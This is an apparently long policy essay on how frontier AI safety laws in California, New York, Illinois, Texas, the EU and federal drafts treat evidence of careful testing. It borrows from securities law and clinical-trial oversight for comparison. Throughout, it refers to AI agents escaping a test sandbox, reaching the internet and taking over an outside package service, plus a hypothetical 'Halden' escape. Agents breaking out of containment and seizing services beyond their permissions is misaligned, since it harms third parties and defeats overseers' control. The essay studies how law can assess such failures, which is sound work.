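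*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the law's approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. The verification is less developed so far. California will receive summaries and incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require an outside party to check that a sandbox works as the developer's framework describes.

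### New York asks for detail, and Illinois adds an audit

New York's amended RAISE Act follows SB 53 closely and has the same good-faith exception (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Phillips-Robins and Singer call the remaining differences "minor but meaningful" (*With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, 2026). The governor signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version in March 2026 (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

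A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic. This difference could matter a good deal to a court, because the requirement is harder to satisfy with general statements and a more detailed framework is easier to compare with the logs. New York also requires the state's agreement before a developer departs from the three-month schedule for internal-use summaries, and it raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations.

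New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period can start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't delay it by declining to conclude that one has. The date on the first internal alert is therefore important evidence of when the period began.

The RAISE Act does not let private parties sue over violations, but like SB 53, it does not affect their other legal rights. It also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible for the harm. For example, OpenAI might point to the flaws in JFrog's package service. That argument would be stronger for the flaw nobody knew about than for the decision to keep using the service after agents had taken it over.

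Illinois goes further and is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 52–5 and the House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it on July 6, 2026. The law takes effect in January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the framework and audit duties don't begin until January 2028.

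The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* resembles the laws in California and New York, including their good-faith exception, but it also requires an audit. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes and explains any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

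This is better evidence than a framework alone, because someone other than the developer has compared what the developer promised with what it did. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. At Halden, an auditor could compare the promised week with the date of the update and look for a deviation record, a dated note of why the company departed from its plan and who approved it. Without one, the explanation would have to come from staff who already knew they were under scrutiny.

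However, the auditor checks compliance with the act and with the developer's own framework, so a developer that promised very little could pass easily. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, although the payment cannot depend on the result and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may forbid the auditor to copy documents or take notes. This is understandable when the documents describe how to breach security, but it could make the findings hard for anyone else to check.

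New York's legislature originally included an audit requirement too. It was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California, New York and Illinois have nonetheless settled on much the same basic document. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

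### Texas protects violations found by testing

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which is not mainly about frontier models, has been in force since January 2026. Among other things, it forbids developing or deploying an AI system with the aim of encouraging self-harm, violence or crime. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

A defendant escapes liability under the act if it discovers the violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". It also qualifies if it discovers the violation through someone else's feedback or by following a state agency's guidelines. Discovery through an internal review counts too, provided that the company substantially complies with a recognized risk management framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a U.S. federal agency. The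 company must have found the violation through that review as well as followed the framework, although lawyers sometimes shorten this to a defense for following the NIST framework.

The key evidence is therefore a record of how the company learned of the problem, such as a dated red-team report. The defense removes one reason not to look for problems, since a company won't be worse off under the act for finding one through testing. But the list of qualifying methods is so broad that it seems to exclude few ways of discovering a violation. The defense also doesn't expressly require the company to fix what it found, although a separate provision gives companies 60 days to cure a violation after the attorney general notifies them.

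The Texas defense would barely help Halden. It excuses violations of the Texas act, but accidentally letting an agent escape is probably not a violation, because the relevant prohibitions require intent. The attorney general also cannot seek a civil penalty for a system that nobody has deployed. A negligence claim by the scheduling firm would fall outside the act.

### The EU protects companies that follow an agreed plan

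The EU's AI Act contains the most direct protection for good faith in testing. Article 57 requires member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised programs where a company develops or tests an AI system with guidance from a public authority. The company and the authority agree on a written plan covering the aims, methods, conditions and timetable.

The authorities cannot fine the company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance "in good faith". If Halden's plan required two people to watch the agent and the log showed only one, Halden would struggle to claim this protection, even if it meant well. The plan is also unusually good evidence because the authority agreed to it in advance and presumably has its own copy.

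Article 57 leaves the company liable for damage to third parties. This seems fair, because the scheduling firm did not agree to the experiment. The authority did, so it can reasonably give up its fines.

Article 60 covers testing certain high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, in real-world conditions outside a regulatory sandbox. The provider must register the test and get a market surveillance authority to approve its testing plan. The test can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Participants must generally give informed consent, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The article also sets a stopping rule, which requires the provider to take immediate measures to reduce the harm after a serious incident or else suspend the test until it has done so.

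But neither article fits a hacking evaluation very well. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. The Act defines real-world testing as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, so an agent's accidental escape from a mock network probably doesn't count. A frontier developer has little reason to seek protection from fines for an internal test that the Act may not regulate.

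Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing, and to reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, so these duties seem to apply even before release if the model is intended for the European market. They probably do not cover a research model that the developer never means to release.

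Evidence of care can affect fines under the EU AI Act. Article 99, which governs most fines, requires authorities to consider whether the infringement was intentional or negligent, what technical and organizational measures the company had in place, whether it reported the infringement itself, and what it did to reduce the harm. Article 101 covers providers of general-purpose models and allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can fine these providers only for intentional or negligent infringements, so a provider that could show it had been careful might not be fined at all.

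A provider can also sign the code of practice for general-purpose models and may then rely on it to demonstrate compliance. The EU finalized the code, which covers transparency, copyright and safety, on July 10, 2025, according to PPC Land (2026). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has said it will focus on whether signatories keep their commitments, while other providers must explain how they comply and can expect more requests for information. The Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

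For the first year, the AI Office went further and promised to treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment. In effect, it accepted a signature as evidence of good faith. That made sense while companies were building new procedures, but a signature is weak evidence of how a company runs a test. The leniency ended on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine these providers.

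In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments, known as the digital omnibus, that would postpone the EU's rules on high-risk systems and let the AI Office run its own regulatory sandbox.

### The Illinois liability shield

In February 2026, before Illinois passed its audit law, State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced a very different bill, SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. Under the bill, a developer that had published two documents would "not be held liable for critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

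The bill called for a safety and security protocol, which the developer also had to follow before releasing the model, and a transparency report, published at release, that summarized the developer's risk assessments and what it had done about the risks. Both documents could contain redactions, and the bill required no audit. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's provision on codes of practice, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. A developer did not need to produce the documents again if it foresaw no material difference between a new model and one it had already evaluated.

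SB 3444's shield covered only "critical harms", meaning death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused in certain ways. In the version with the missing update, Halden was negligent and would have to pay for taking the scheduling firm offline for two days. Oddly, if the same mistake had let the agent shut down hospitals and kill 100 patients, the bill might have protected Halden completely.

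It is less clear how the shield would have applied to a test. Its conditions referred to a model's release, but a research model kept inside the company has no release and no accompanying transparency report. A court might have decided that such a model could not qualify, or that one of the alternative routes was enough. Either way, the protocol mainly concerned harm from using and distributing models, so a developer could have satisfied it without saying much about its sandboxes.

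OpenAI supported SB 3444. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, testified for the bill and warned of "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", PPC Land reported. A company spokesperson said it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. There is a reasonable argument here for protecting careful developers, since a developer that faces ruin over any mistake may do less testing or move it somewhere with weaker rules. But the bill would have protected careless developers too.

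*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that fault typically does not matter when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Gabriel Weil of Touro University objected that the bill gave near-total protection from liability for extreme events in return for a very weak requirement.

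Weil's objection seems stronger than Lior's. Lior is right about activities such as blasting, but it is unsettled whether AI testing belongs with them, and the bill would have allowed claims for recklessness as well as intent. Neither required document shows whether a developer took reasonable care. A company could publish both, follow its protocol and still forget to install an update.

The bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote in April that sweeping liability relief was "highly unlikely" to be in the final version. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony for OpenAI in May that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent rules, and that some people had taken its silence on the safe harbor as an endorsement.

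That explanation is not very convincing, because the shield was the bill's central provision and the company had backed the bill without objecting to the shield. Still, the change had practical consequences. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the bill that became the audit law. In August, the month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI also publicly backed California's SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that this might help prevent a catastrophe but could also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

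### The federal drafts

Congress could replace much of this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the bipartisan FRONTIER Act in July 2026, and in October *Politico* published a leaked draft of a bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that both bills would require outside evaluators to assess developers' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Both would override state laws that govern frontier AI, including those in California, New York and Illinois. If either became law before 2028, the Illinois audits might never begin.

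Hashim reports that Anthropic's draft bill, unlike the FRONTIER Act, has no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a legal research group, predicts that evaluators would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft does forbid payment that depends on the result and requires evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. But a developer could still choose a more agreeable evaluator the following year. A court would probably have to examine the evaluator's qualifications and methods before giving a clean report much weight.

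Anthropic's draft would also make it hard to stop a dangerous model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe, defined by about the same thresholds as California's. The court would not defer to the department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of not issuing one. An escape like OpenAI's would be useful evidence, but probably not enough without proof that something much worse was about to happen.

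On testing, Hashim says the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act, including with good provisions on security and on handling "containment failure", the problem OpenAI had. Neither Hashim nor Stanciuc mentions a liability shield or a defense for careful testing in either bill.

The draft could still affect lawsuits by limiting the states. Hashim writes that it would stop state courts from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. California might still get a court order to repair a sandbox, but it is doubtful whether it could get one to stop using a model. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and the company would revise it.

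### The laws and bills compared

| Law or bill | Evidence required | Legal effect | Is testing before release covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Published framework, compliance with it, and summaries of internal-use risk assessments | Up to $1 million per violation; good-faith exception for statements only; other claims unaffected | Partly, through the rules on internal use |
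| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Much the same, with a framework "in detail" | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; same exception; other claims unaffected | Partly, as in California |
| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | Much the same as California, plus a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million; same exception; other claims unaffected | Partly, and the audit can check it |
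| Texas AI act (in force) | Proof that the company found the violation through testing, feedback, agency guidelines or a qualifying internal review | Defense to liability under the act | No civil penalty for a system that nobody has deployed |
| EU regulatory sandbox | Compliance with an agreed plan and good-faith adherence to official guidance | No fines under the AI Act; still liable to third parties | Yes, inside the supervised program |
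| EU real-world testing | Approved plan, registration and, generally, informed consent | Permission to test certain high-risk systems; still liable for damage | Yes, but not ordinary laboratory tests |
| EU code of practice | Signature and compliance with its commitments | A way to demonstrate compliance; considered when setting fines | Probably, if the model is headed for the EU market |
| Illinois SB 3444 (not enacted) | Published protocol and report, or an alternative route, with no intent or recklessness | No liability for critical harms | Unclear for a model that is never released |
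| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Assessment by outside evaluators who meet set standards | Would override state frontier AI laws; no liability shield reported | Evaluators would assess models and practices |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked) | Assessment by evaluators who can certify themselves | Would override state frontier AI laws and limit orders to block a model; no liability shield reported | Includes provisions on containment failure |

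## How does securities law tell an honest forecast or trade from a dishonest one?

American securities law has long dealt with a problem much like the AI developer's. A company predicts strong sales, or its chief executive sells shares, and soon afterwards the share price collapses. Investors say management knew what was coming, while management says it acted in good faith. Lawmakers and courts have developed fairly detailed rules about which evidence should settle such disputes, and researchers have measured how executives got around one of them.

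### The safe harbor for forecasts

Managers used to keep quiet about what they expected because a wrong forecast could bring a class action. In 1995, Congress tried to change this with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which contains a safe harbor for forward-looking statements such as revenue projections, management's plans and the assumptions behind them.

Under the U.S. Code, a company has two main ways to defeat an investor's claim over a forecast. It wins if it identified the statement as forward-looking and added "meaningful cautionary statements" about important factors that could make the results materially different. It also wins if the investor cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. For a company's own statement, the investor must prove that an executive officer made or approved it with that knowledge.

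Either a good warning or a lack of actual knowledge that the forecast was false is enough by itself for the safe harbor to apply. Writing about the appeals court decision in *Slayton v. American Express*, the law firm Paul, Weiss (2010) says that a good warning protects a company even if the speaker allegedly knew the forecast was false. A company that gave a useless warning is also protected if its executives were only reckless, because recklessness is not actual knowledge.

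The safe harbor applies only to private lawsuits, so the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can still bring a case. It also doesn't cover statements made in an initial public offering, and a company loses it for three years after certain convictions or antifraud orders. That last condition would suit AI testing quite well, since a developer that has recently misled people has a weaker claim to the benefit of the doubt.

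The actual-knowledge rule would be a poor fit for risky AI testing. If lawmakers copied it, Halden would escape liability whenever its head of testing had not read the engineer's warning, however obvious the danger. Even the failed Illinois liability shield would have left developers liable for recklessness.

### Why a vague or outdated warning fails

On May 15, 2001, American Express reported a quarterly loss of $182 million on its high-yield debt, which included junk bonds. It said it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower", but warned that the high-yield sector might deteriorate, which could cause more losses. Two months later, the company announced a further loss of $826 million.

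The court in *Slayton* found the warning close to boilerplate, standard wording that a company could attach to almost anything. According to Paul, Weiss, the court reasoned that American Express had in effect told investors that its portfolio would lose money if the portfolio deteriorated. The company had also used the same wording in earlier filings, before it received new information about the debt, so the wording was unlikely to be specific to this forecast.

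A warning can also fail because the risk it describes has already materialized. Harman, a maker of audio and car electronics, told analysts in April 2007 that its plan to sell 618,000 portable navigation devices that year was "proceeding", although it had sold only 300,000 in nine months. Its annual report warned in general terms that new products might not succeed. Investors who sued alleged that Harman had changed the design early that year, making all its older stock obsolete, and that by June it had agreed to sell 100,000 devices at $110 below their usual price of $350. In September, the company forecast further growth with much the same warnings as before.

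Judge Rogers (2015) held in *In re Harman International Industries, Inc. Securities Litigation* that these warnings could not protect Harman if the allegations were true. Investors had heard that inventory was piling up, but not that it was obsolete. The opinion borrows a comparison to a hiker who warns a companion about a ditch while knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away. The ruling only let the case continue, so it did not establish that Harman had deceived anyone.

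The same reasoning applies to a developer's risk assessments. Suppose Halden's assessment, written the day after an agent got out through the link in rehearsal, states that an agent "may" get out that way. An executive who relied on it to approve the test would have been misled. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on May 26, so an assessment for the July 7 restart that still described this as only a possibility would be poor evidence of care. An auditor could also compare the assessments for successive tests. If the wording stayed the same after an escape, probably nobody had reconsidered the risk.

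The same case law makes allowance for people who tried to foresee a problem but got the details wrong. Rogers accepted that a company need not name the exact factor that defeats its forecast, as long as it warned of risks of similar significance. By that standard, if a developer seriously assessed the risk of escape through the package service, the assessment would still count in its favor even if agents then used a flaw that nobody knew about.

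But the safe harbor itself shouldn't extend to risky AI testing. A warning helps investors because they can read it and decide whether the likely return is worth the risk. The hospital scheduling firm had no such choice, and a notice on Halden's website that its agents might escape would not have given the firm one. The safe harbor also protects only what a company says. It shielded American Express's forecast about its bonds but did not address whether buying them was prudent.

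The closest match in AI is therefore a developer's public statements about its tests, such as the assurances about secure sandboxes that California says were misleading. But a statement like "we monitor every test" describes the present, so it isn't a forecast. California's SB 53 is also stricter, because it excuses a wrong statement only if the statement was both honest and reasonable.

### Inferring what someone knew

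Executives rarely write down that they intend to deceive, so investors usually have to prove intent indirectly. The 1995 Act requires their complaint to state facts that create a "strong inference" of the required state of mind. Congress did not define the phrase, and the *Harvard Law Review*'s *Private Securities Litigation Reform Act* (2007) describes the disarray that followed among the appeals courts.

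In *Tellabs, Inc. v. Makor Issues & Rights, Ltd.* (2007), the Supreme Court explained how judges should decide whether a securities fraud complaint adequately alleges intent to deceive. Justice Ginsburg's opinion told judges to assume that the alleged facts are true, consider them together, and compare the inference of intent with innocent explanations. The complaint survives only if a reasonable person would find the inference of intent "cogent and at least as compelling as any opposing inference". Investors can therefore proceed if the two inferences are equally compelling, but at trial they must show that their version is more likely than not. A motive such as personal profit helps their case, but they can succeed without one.

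American Express won *Slayton* on this test despite its poor warning, though the court called it a close case. Management had heard that the portfolio would probably deteriorate further and did not know by how much, which suggested that it knew the forecast was misleading. But the investors pointed to nothing showing that anyone believed the remaining losses would exceed $182 million, and they alleged no motive for deceiving shareholders.

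The same comparison applies to OpenAI's July 7 restart. Whoever approved it may have known that agents would probably find another way out and wanted the results anyway, or may have believed the repairs had worked. The second explanation looks somewhat stronger on the public evidence, because the repairs would make less sense if OpenAI's leaders expected another escape. A note from an engineer objecting to the restart could easily reverse that judgment.

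California doesn't have to meet the *Tellabs* test, which governs private securities suits. Lawmakers shouldn't apply it to people harmed by AI testing either, at least until those people have seen the developer's records. Under Ginsburg's opinion, omissions and ambiguities in a complaint count against an inference of intent, so a developer would benefit from revealing little. The Tellabs shareholders had the company's public statements and cited 27 confidential sources, whereas a scheduling firm that has just lost its system may not know which company's agent was responsible. Courts should compare the rival explanations only after both sides have the logs.

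### Trading plans fixed in advance

Executives often know important facts about their company that the public does not, and trading on such information is illegal. If an executive sells shares shortly before bad news, outsiders may struggle to tell whether knowing about it influenced the decision. The SEC's Rule 10b5-1, adopted in 2000, lets executives avoid this problem by planning their trades before they have such information.

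The rule provides an affirmative defense. According to the SEC's *Insider Trading Arrangements and Related Disclosures* (2022), the executive must show that she committed to the trade before learning the inside information, for instance in a written plan. The plan must fix the amount, price and date, set a formula for them, or leave the executive no later influence over the trades. The trade must follow the plan exactly. The executive must also have adopted the plan in good faith and not to evade the law.

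For example, an executive might plan in January to sell 1,000 shares on the first day of each month. In March, she learns that the company's largest customer is leaving. She can still sell on April 1, because she made that decision before she knew.

The original rule had serious gaps. Trading could start on the day an executive adopted the plan, when she might already know of bad news that the public would hear the following week. She could cancel at any time, even because of inside information. A drug company executive could schedule a sale for just before a trial's results were announced, then let it go ahead if she learned they were bad and cancel it if they were good. Some executives adopted several plans and later dropped the less profitable ones.

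Outsiders could see little of this. Companies did not have to publish the plans, and 99% of the forms that recorded many of the sales were filed with the SEC on paper. The agency kept the paper forms in a reading room and destroyed them after 90 days.

*Gaming the System* (Larcker, Lynch and colleagues, 2021) uses data from a firm that had scanned the forms. It covers 20,595 plans, under which 10,123 executives at 2,140 companies sold $105.3 billion of stock between January 2016 and May 2020. For each plan, it measures the time from adoption to the first sale and compares the stock's performance with its industry's over the next 120 trading days. If the stock did worse than the industry, the executive had avoided a loss by selling.

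When executives made their first sale within 30 days of adopting a plan, the shares then trailed their industry by 2.5% on average. The gap was 1.5% for waits of 30 to 60 days, and longer waits showed no sign of avoided losses. About half of the plans covered only one sale. Executives with those plans avoided losses however long they waited, and the gap reached 4% for the shortest waits. Shares also trailed their industry by 2% to 3% when an executive adopted a plan and sold before that quarter's earnings announcement.

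These results are hard to explain if every executive adopted a plan without knowing what was coming. Larcker and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot show that any particular sale was improper, and an average could include many honest sellers. The study is also better evidence that executives abuse these plans than that a mandatory waiting period would stop them. Executives who chose to wait may have been more scrupulous, in which case forcing the others to wait might lead them to find another way to trade on what they know.

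### The 2022 reforms

The SEC tightened the rule in December 2022. Directors and senior officers must now wait to trade under a plan until 90 days after adopting it or two business days after the company publishes its results for that quarter, whichever is later, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other people must wait 30 days, but the company itself has no waiting period. Changing the amount, price or timing of a trade counts as adopting a new plan, so the wait starts again.

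The SEC considered several studies before choosing these waiting periods, but admitted that the studies did not establish a precise length. Some had found unusual profits well after 60 days. A longer wait would prevent more abuse, but it might also discourage executives from using plans at all.

The new rule also restricts overlapping plans and allows only one single-trade plan in any 12 months. Directors and officers must certify that they know of no important inside information when they adopt a plan, and companies must disclose these plans every quarter. The duty of good faith, which used to apply when someone entered into a plan, now continues afterward. Executives must have "acted in good faith with respect to" the plan, as quoted in Jones Day's *SEC Adopts Final Rules Regarding Rule 10b5-1 Trading Plans and Related Disclosures* (2022). An executive who persuades the company to delay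 bad news until after a planned sale would probably fail this condition, even if the plan was honest when she adopted it.

A pre-registered test plan, which a developer dates and files before a test begins, relies on the same idea. Once Halden fixes its monitoring and stopping rule in advance, it can't later invent standards that the test happens to have met. But the abuses of Rule 10b5-1 show that the plan would prove very little if Halden could file three plans and produce whichever one matched events, or change the plan the night before the test without leaving a trace.

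The waiting period applies less well to AI testing. Inside information loses its value once the company publishes its results, but a flaw in a sandbox stays dangerous until someone fixes it. A wait before a test therefore helps only if someone uses it to attack the sandbox or review the plan.

The trading defense lets an executive carry out her planned trades despite what she has learned since making the plan, but a head of testing who learns of an escape must stop the test. If she continues because the plan says so, the plan is no defense, and her decision may well be reckless. The SEC worries about executives who cancel trades selectively, but a developer should always be free to stop a test early. An ordinary share sale is lawful unless the seller misuses information, so evidence of an earlier decision can fully rebut a charge of insider trading, whereas evidence that Halden planned its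 test months ago would not show that the test was safe.

### Directors who never asked about safety

Delaware company law governs OpenAI Group and Anthropic because both are incorporated there. It limits when a developer's directors can excuse themselves by saying that nobody told them about a leaking sandbox, even if that is true.

The rule comes from *In re Caremark* (1996), which concerned a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million over alleged illegal payments to doctors. Delaware's Court of Chancery said that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed about whether the company is obeying the law. The standard is lenient, because directors are liable only if they make no real attempt to create such a system, or create one and then consciously ignore the information it provides. For many years, claims under this rule almost always failed.

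In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder's claim proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, for failing to oversee food safety before a listeria outbreak that killed three people. The shareholder had obtained the board's records and alleged that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time for discussing the subject and no procedure for hearing about problems. Managers had received several reports of contamination, but the minutes showed no sign that the board had heard of them. Blue Bell replied that it followed food safety regulations and that managers discussed operations with the board. The court found that neither point showed that the directors had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

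The Court of Chancery reasoned similarly in 2021 about Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the full board did not discuss it regularly, and management mentioned it when it chose to. The court also found it plausible that directors had treated the first crash as a public relations problem instead of asking whether the aircraft was safe. The directors later settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

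Missing records counted against the directors in both cases. Delaware shareholders can inspect certain company records before they sue, and if those records contain no discussion of safety, a court may infer that there wasn't any. Neither case had gone to trial, so the directors might still have shown that the discussions took place. But the inference is reasonable, because boards normally keep minutes of matters they consider important. Inspecting the records avoids the difficulty with *Tellabs*, since the shareholders see some internal evidence before they have to make their case.

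This approach suits frontier developers well, because keeping dangerous agents contained is arguably as central to their business as clean ice cream was to Blue Bell's. OpenAI's board papers from May 26 to July 7 would show whether directors had any regular way to hear about escapes. If they had none, that would be evidence against them even if each was honestly unaware of the problem. Blue Bell's failed argument also suggests that publishing a framework under SB 53 would not prove that a board was overseeing tests.

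However, directors owe this duty to the company and its shareholders, so any damages normally go to the company. The hospital scheduling firm could use the minutes as evidence in its own negligence claim, but it could not sue Halden's directors for breaching their oversight duty. The duty is also too lenient to serve as a standard of care for testing. A board that heard a monthly report on containment and responded sincerely but badly would probably satisfy *Caremark*, even if agents kept escaping.

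## How do clinical trials show that a dangerous experiment was run responsibly?

Securities law mostly concerns what a company said and knew. Clinical trials are closer to AI testing, because researchers deliberately expose people to a treatment that may hurt them in order to learn what it does. Over several decades, medicine has developed records that cover a trial from its first approval to its last injury report.

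The main international standard for clinical trials is ICH E6(R3), a good clinical practice guideline that drug regulators and companies wrote together through the International Council for Harmonisation. Its principles and first annex took effect in the European Union on July 23, 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E6 Good clinical practice*. A second annex takes effect on January 15, 2027.

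### The records a trial leaves behind

A trial can't begin until an ethics committee, which American law calls an institutional review board, has approved it. The committee weighs the risks against the likely benefits and checks what the researchers will tell participants. It works mainly from the protocol, the written plan for the trial. According to *Sequential methods and trial protocols*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, a protocol explains why the trial is worth running, sets out its scientific design and serves as its operations manual. The manual is the most useful part after an accident because it specifies in advance who may take part, what they receive and how staff will monitor them, so anyone can later compare it with what happened.

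Researchers then register the trial in a public database such as ClinicalTrials.gov and list the outcomes they intend to measure. The database keeps a dated copy of each version, so anyone can see what was changed later. American law exempts most phase 1 trials from registration. This is a weakness because these trials are usually the first in humans, when researchers know least about the drug.

During the trial, the guideline allows researchers to depart from the protocol without prior approval only to remove an immediate hazard to participants. They must document every deviation and explain the important ones. Corrections to the data must leave the original entry visible, so a court can often see both versions.

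A change of plan is weak evidence of bad faith. *Methodological changes made to NIHR-funded randomised controlled trials* (Mott, Fitzmaurice and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 publicly funded British trials and found that 90 had changed their methods. It counted 846 changes, nearly half of them in the first year, but found a stated reason for only 204. If three quarters of the changes in respectable trials have no recorded reason, a missing reason probably reflects poor record-keeping more often than dishonesty. A dated reason still helps a researcher who has one, because a convincing one is hard to produce after an accident.

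Reports of injuries are more urgent. Researchers must immediately tell the sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, about serious adverse events. Under American rules, the sponsor then has seven days to tell the regulator about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction that the drug may have caused, and 15 days if the reaction was serious but not life-threatening. New York's 72-hour deadline for AI incidents is shorter than either. But a drug sponsor that learns of an imminent hazard should change the trial as quickly as possible and deal with the paperwork afterward.

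### An outside committee that can see the results

In many trials, neither the researchers nor the participants know who is receiving the drug and who is receiving a placebo. This keeps their hopes from influencing the results, but it could also cause them to miss a pattern of injuries. Larger trials therefore often have a data monitoring committee, which sees each group's results as they accumulate. University of Washington's *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of lecture notes, describes a typical committee as three to nine outside experts who meet once or twice a year. The committee recommends whether to continue the trial, and the sponsor makes the final decision but almost always accepts the recommendation.

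*Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance from the U.S. Food and Drug Administration (FDA), sets out how such committees should work. The sponsor appoints the committee, but the members should be independent of the sponsor and of the trial. They should agree to a charter covering conflicts of interest, the meeting schedule and the planned analyses, ideally before the first participant enrolls. They should also keep minutes and send the sponsor a written report that explains any change they recommend.

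This arrangement separates the people who want the results from the people who advise on whether to continue. At Halden, the head of testing had promised results by Friday and also decided what to do about the engineer's warning. If an outside committee had received the warning and advised going ahead, its minutes would be fairly good evidence that her decision was honest. If it had advised stopping and she had gone ahead anyway, the minutes would be among the most damaging evidence against her.

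The committee must also consider developments outside its own trial. The FDA notes that the results of a related trial may affect whether an ongoing one should continue, and it may ask the sponsor to confirm that the committee has seen them. The UK's AI Security Institute began its evaluation four days after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face intrusion. A similar committee overseeing that evaluation would have had to discuss the announcement and record in its minutes why it chose to go ahead.

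FDA regulations require a monitoring committee only for certain emergency trials conducted without participants' consent, although the agency strongly recommends one whenever participants risk death or serious illness. A committee that meets twice a year would be too slow to oversee a week-long hacking test. For short trials, the FDA suggests pausing before each increase in dose, or appointing an independent monitor who can act quickly. Either could work for AI testing. For example, a pause for outside review before July 7 would have given someone outside OpenAI a chance to question the restart.

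### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

A committee that checks the results many times is more likely to mistake chance for a real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment did nothing. A useless drug has a 5% chance of appearing to make a difference if the committee checks the data once, and about a 14% chance if it checks five times.

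Suppose a drug does nothing and the data arrive in five equal batches. We can convert the difference between the drug and placebo groups in each batch into a score with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. By chance alone, such a score is above 1.96 or below −1.96 in 5% of cases. If the committee tested each batch separately, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%.

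But the committee looks at all the data so far. After k batches, it adds up the k scores to get a total, S, and divides by √k so that the standard deviation is 1 again:

Z = S / √k

The committee raises a false alarm if Z is ever beyond ±1.96. Successive values of Z are correlated because they share data. Half of the data at the second look was already there at the first, so the correlation between those two values is √(1/2), or about 0.71. A trial whose Z was within ±1.96 at the first look is therefore somewhat more likely than usual to be within it at the second.

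The University of Washington notes give the total chance of a false alarm as 5% with one look at the data, 8.3% with two, 10.7% with three, 12.6% with four and 14.2% with five. Each extra look adds less than the one before, but the total keeps rising. It reaches 19.3% with ten looks, and with unlimited looks a false alarm is certain.

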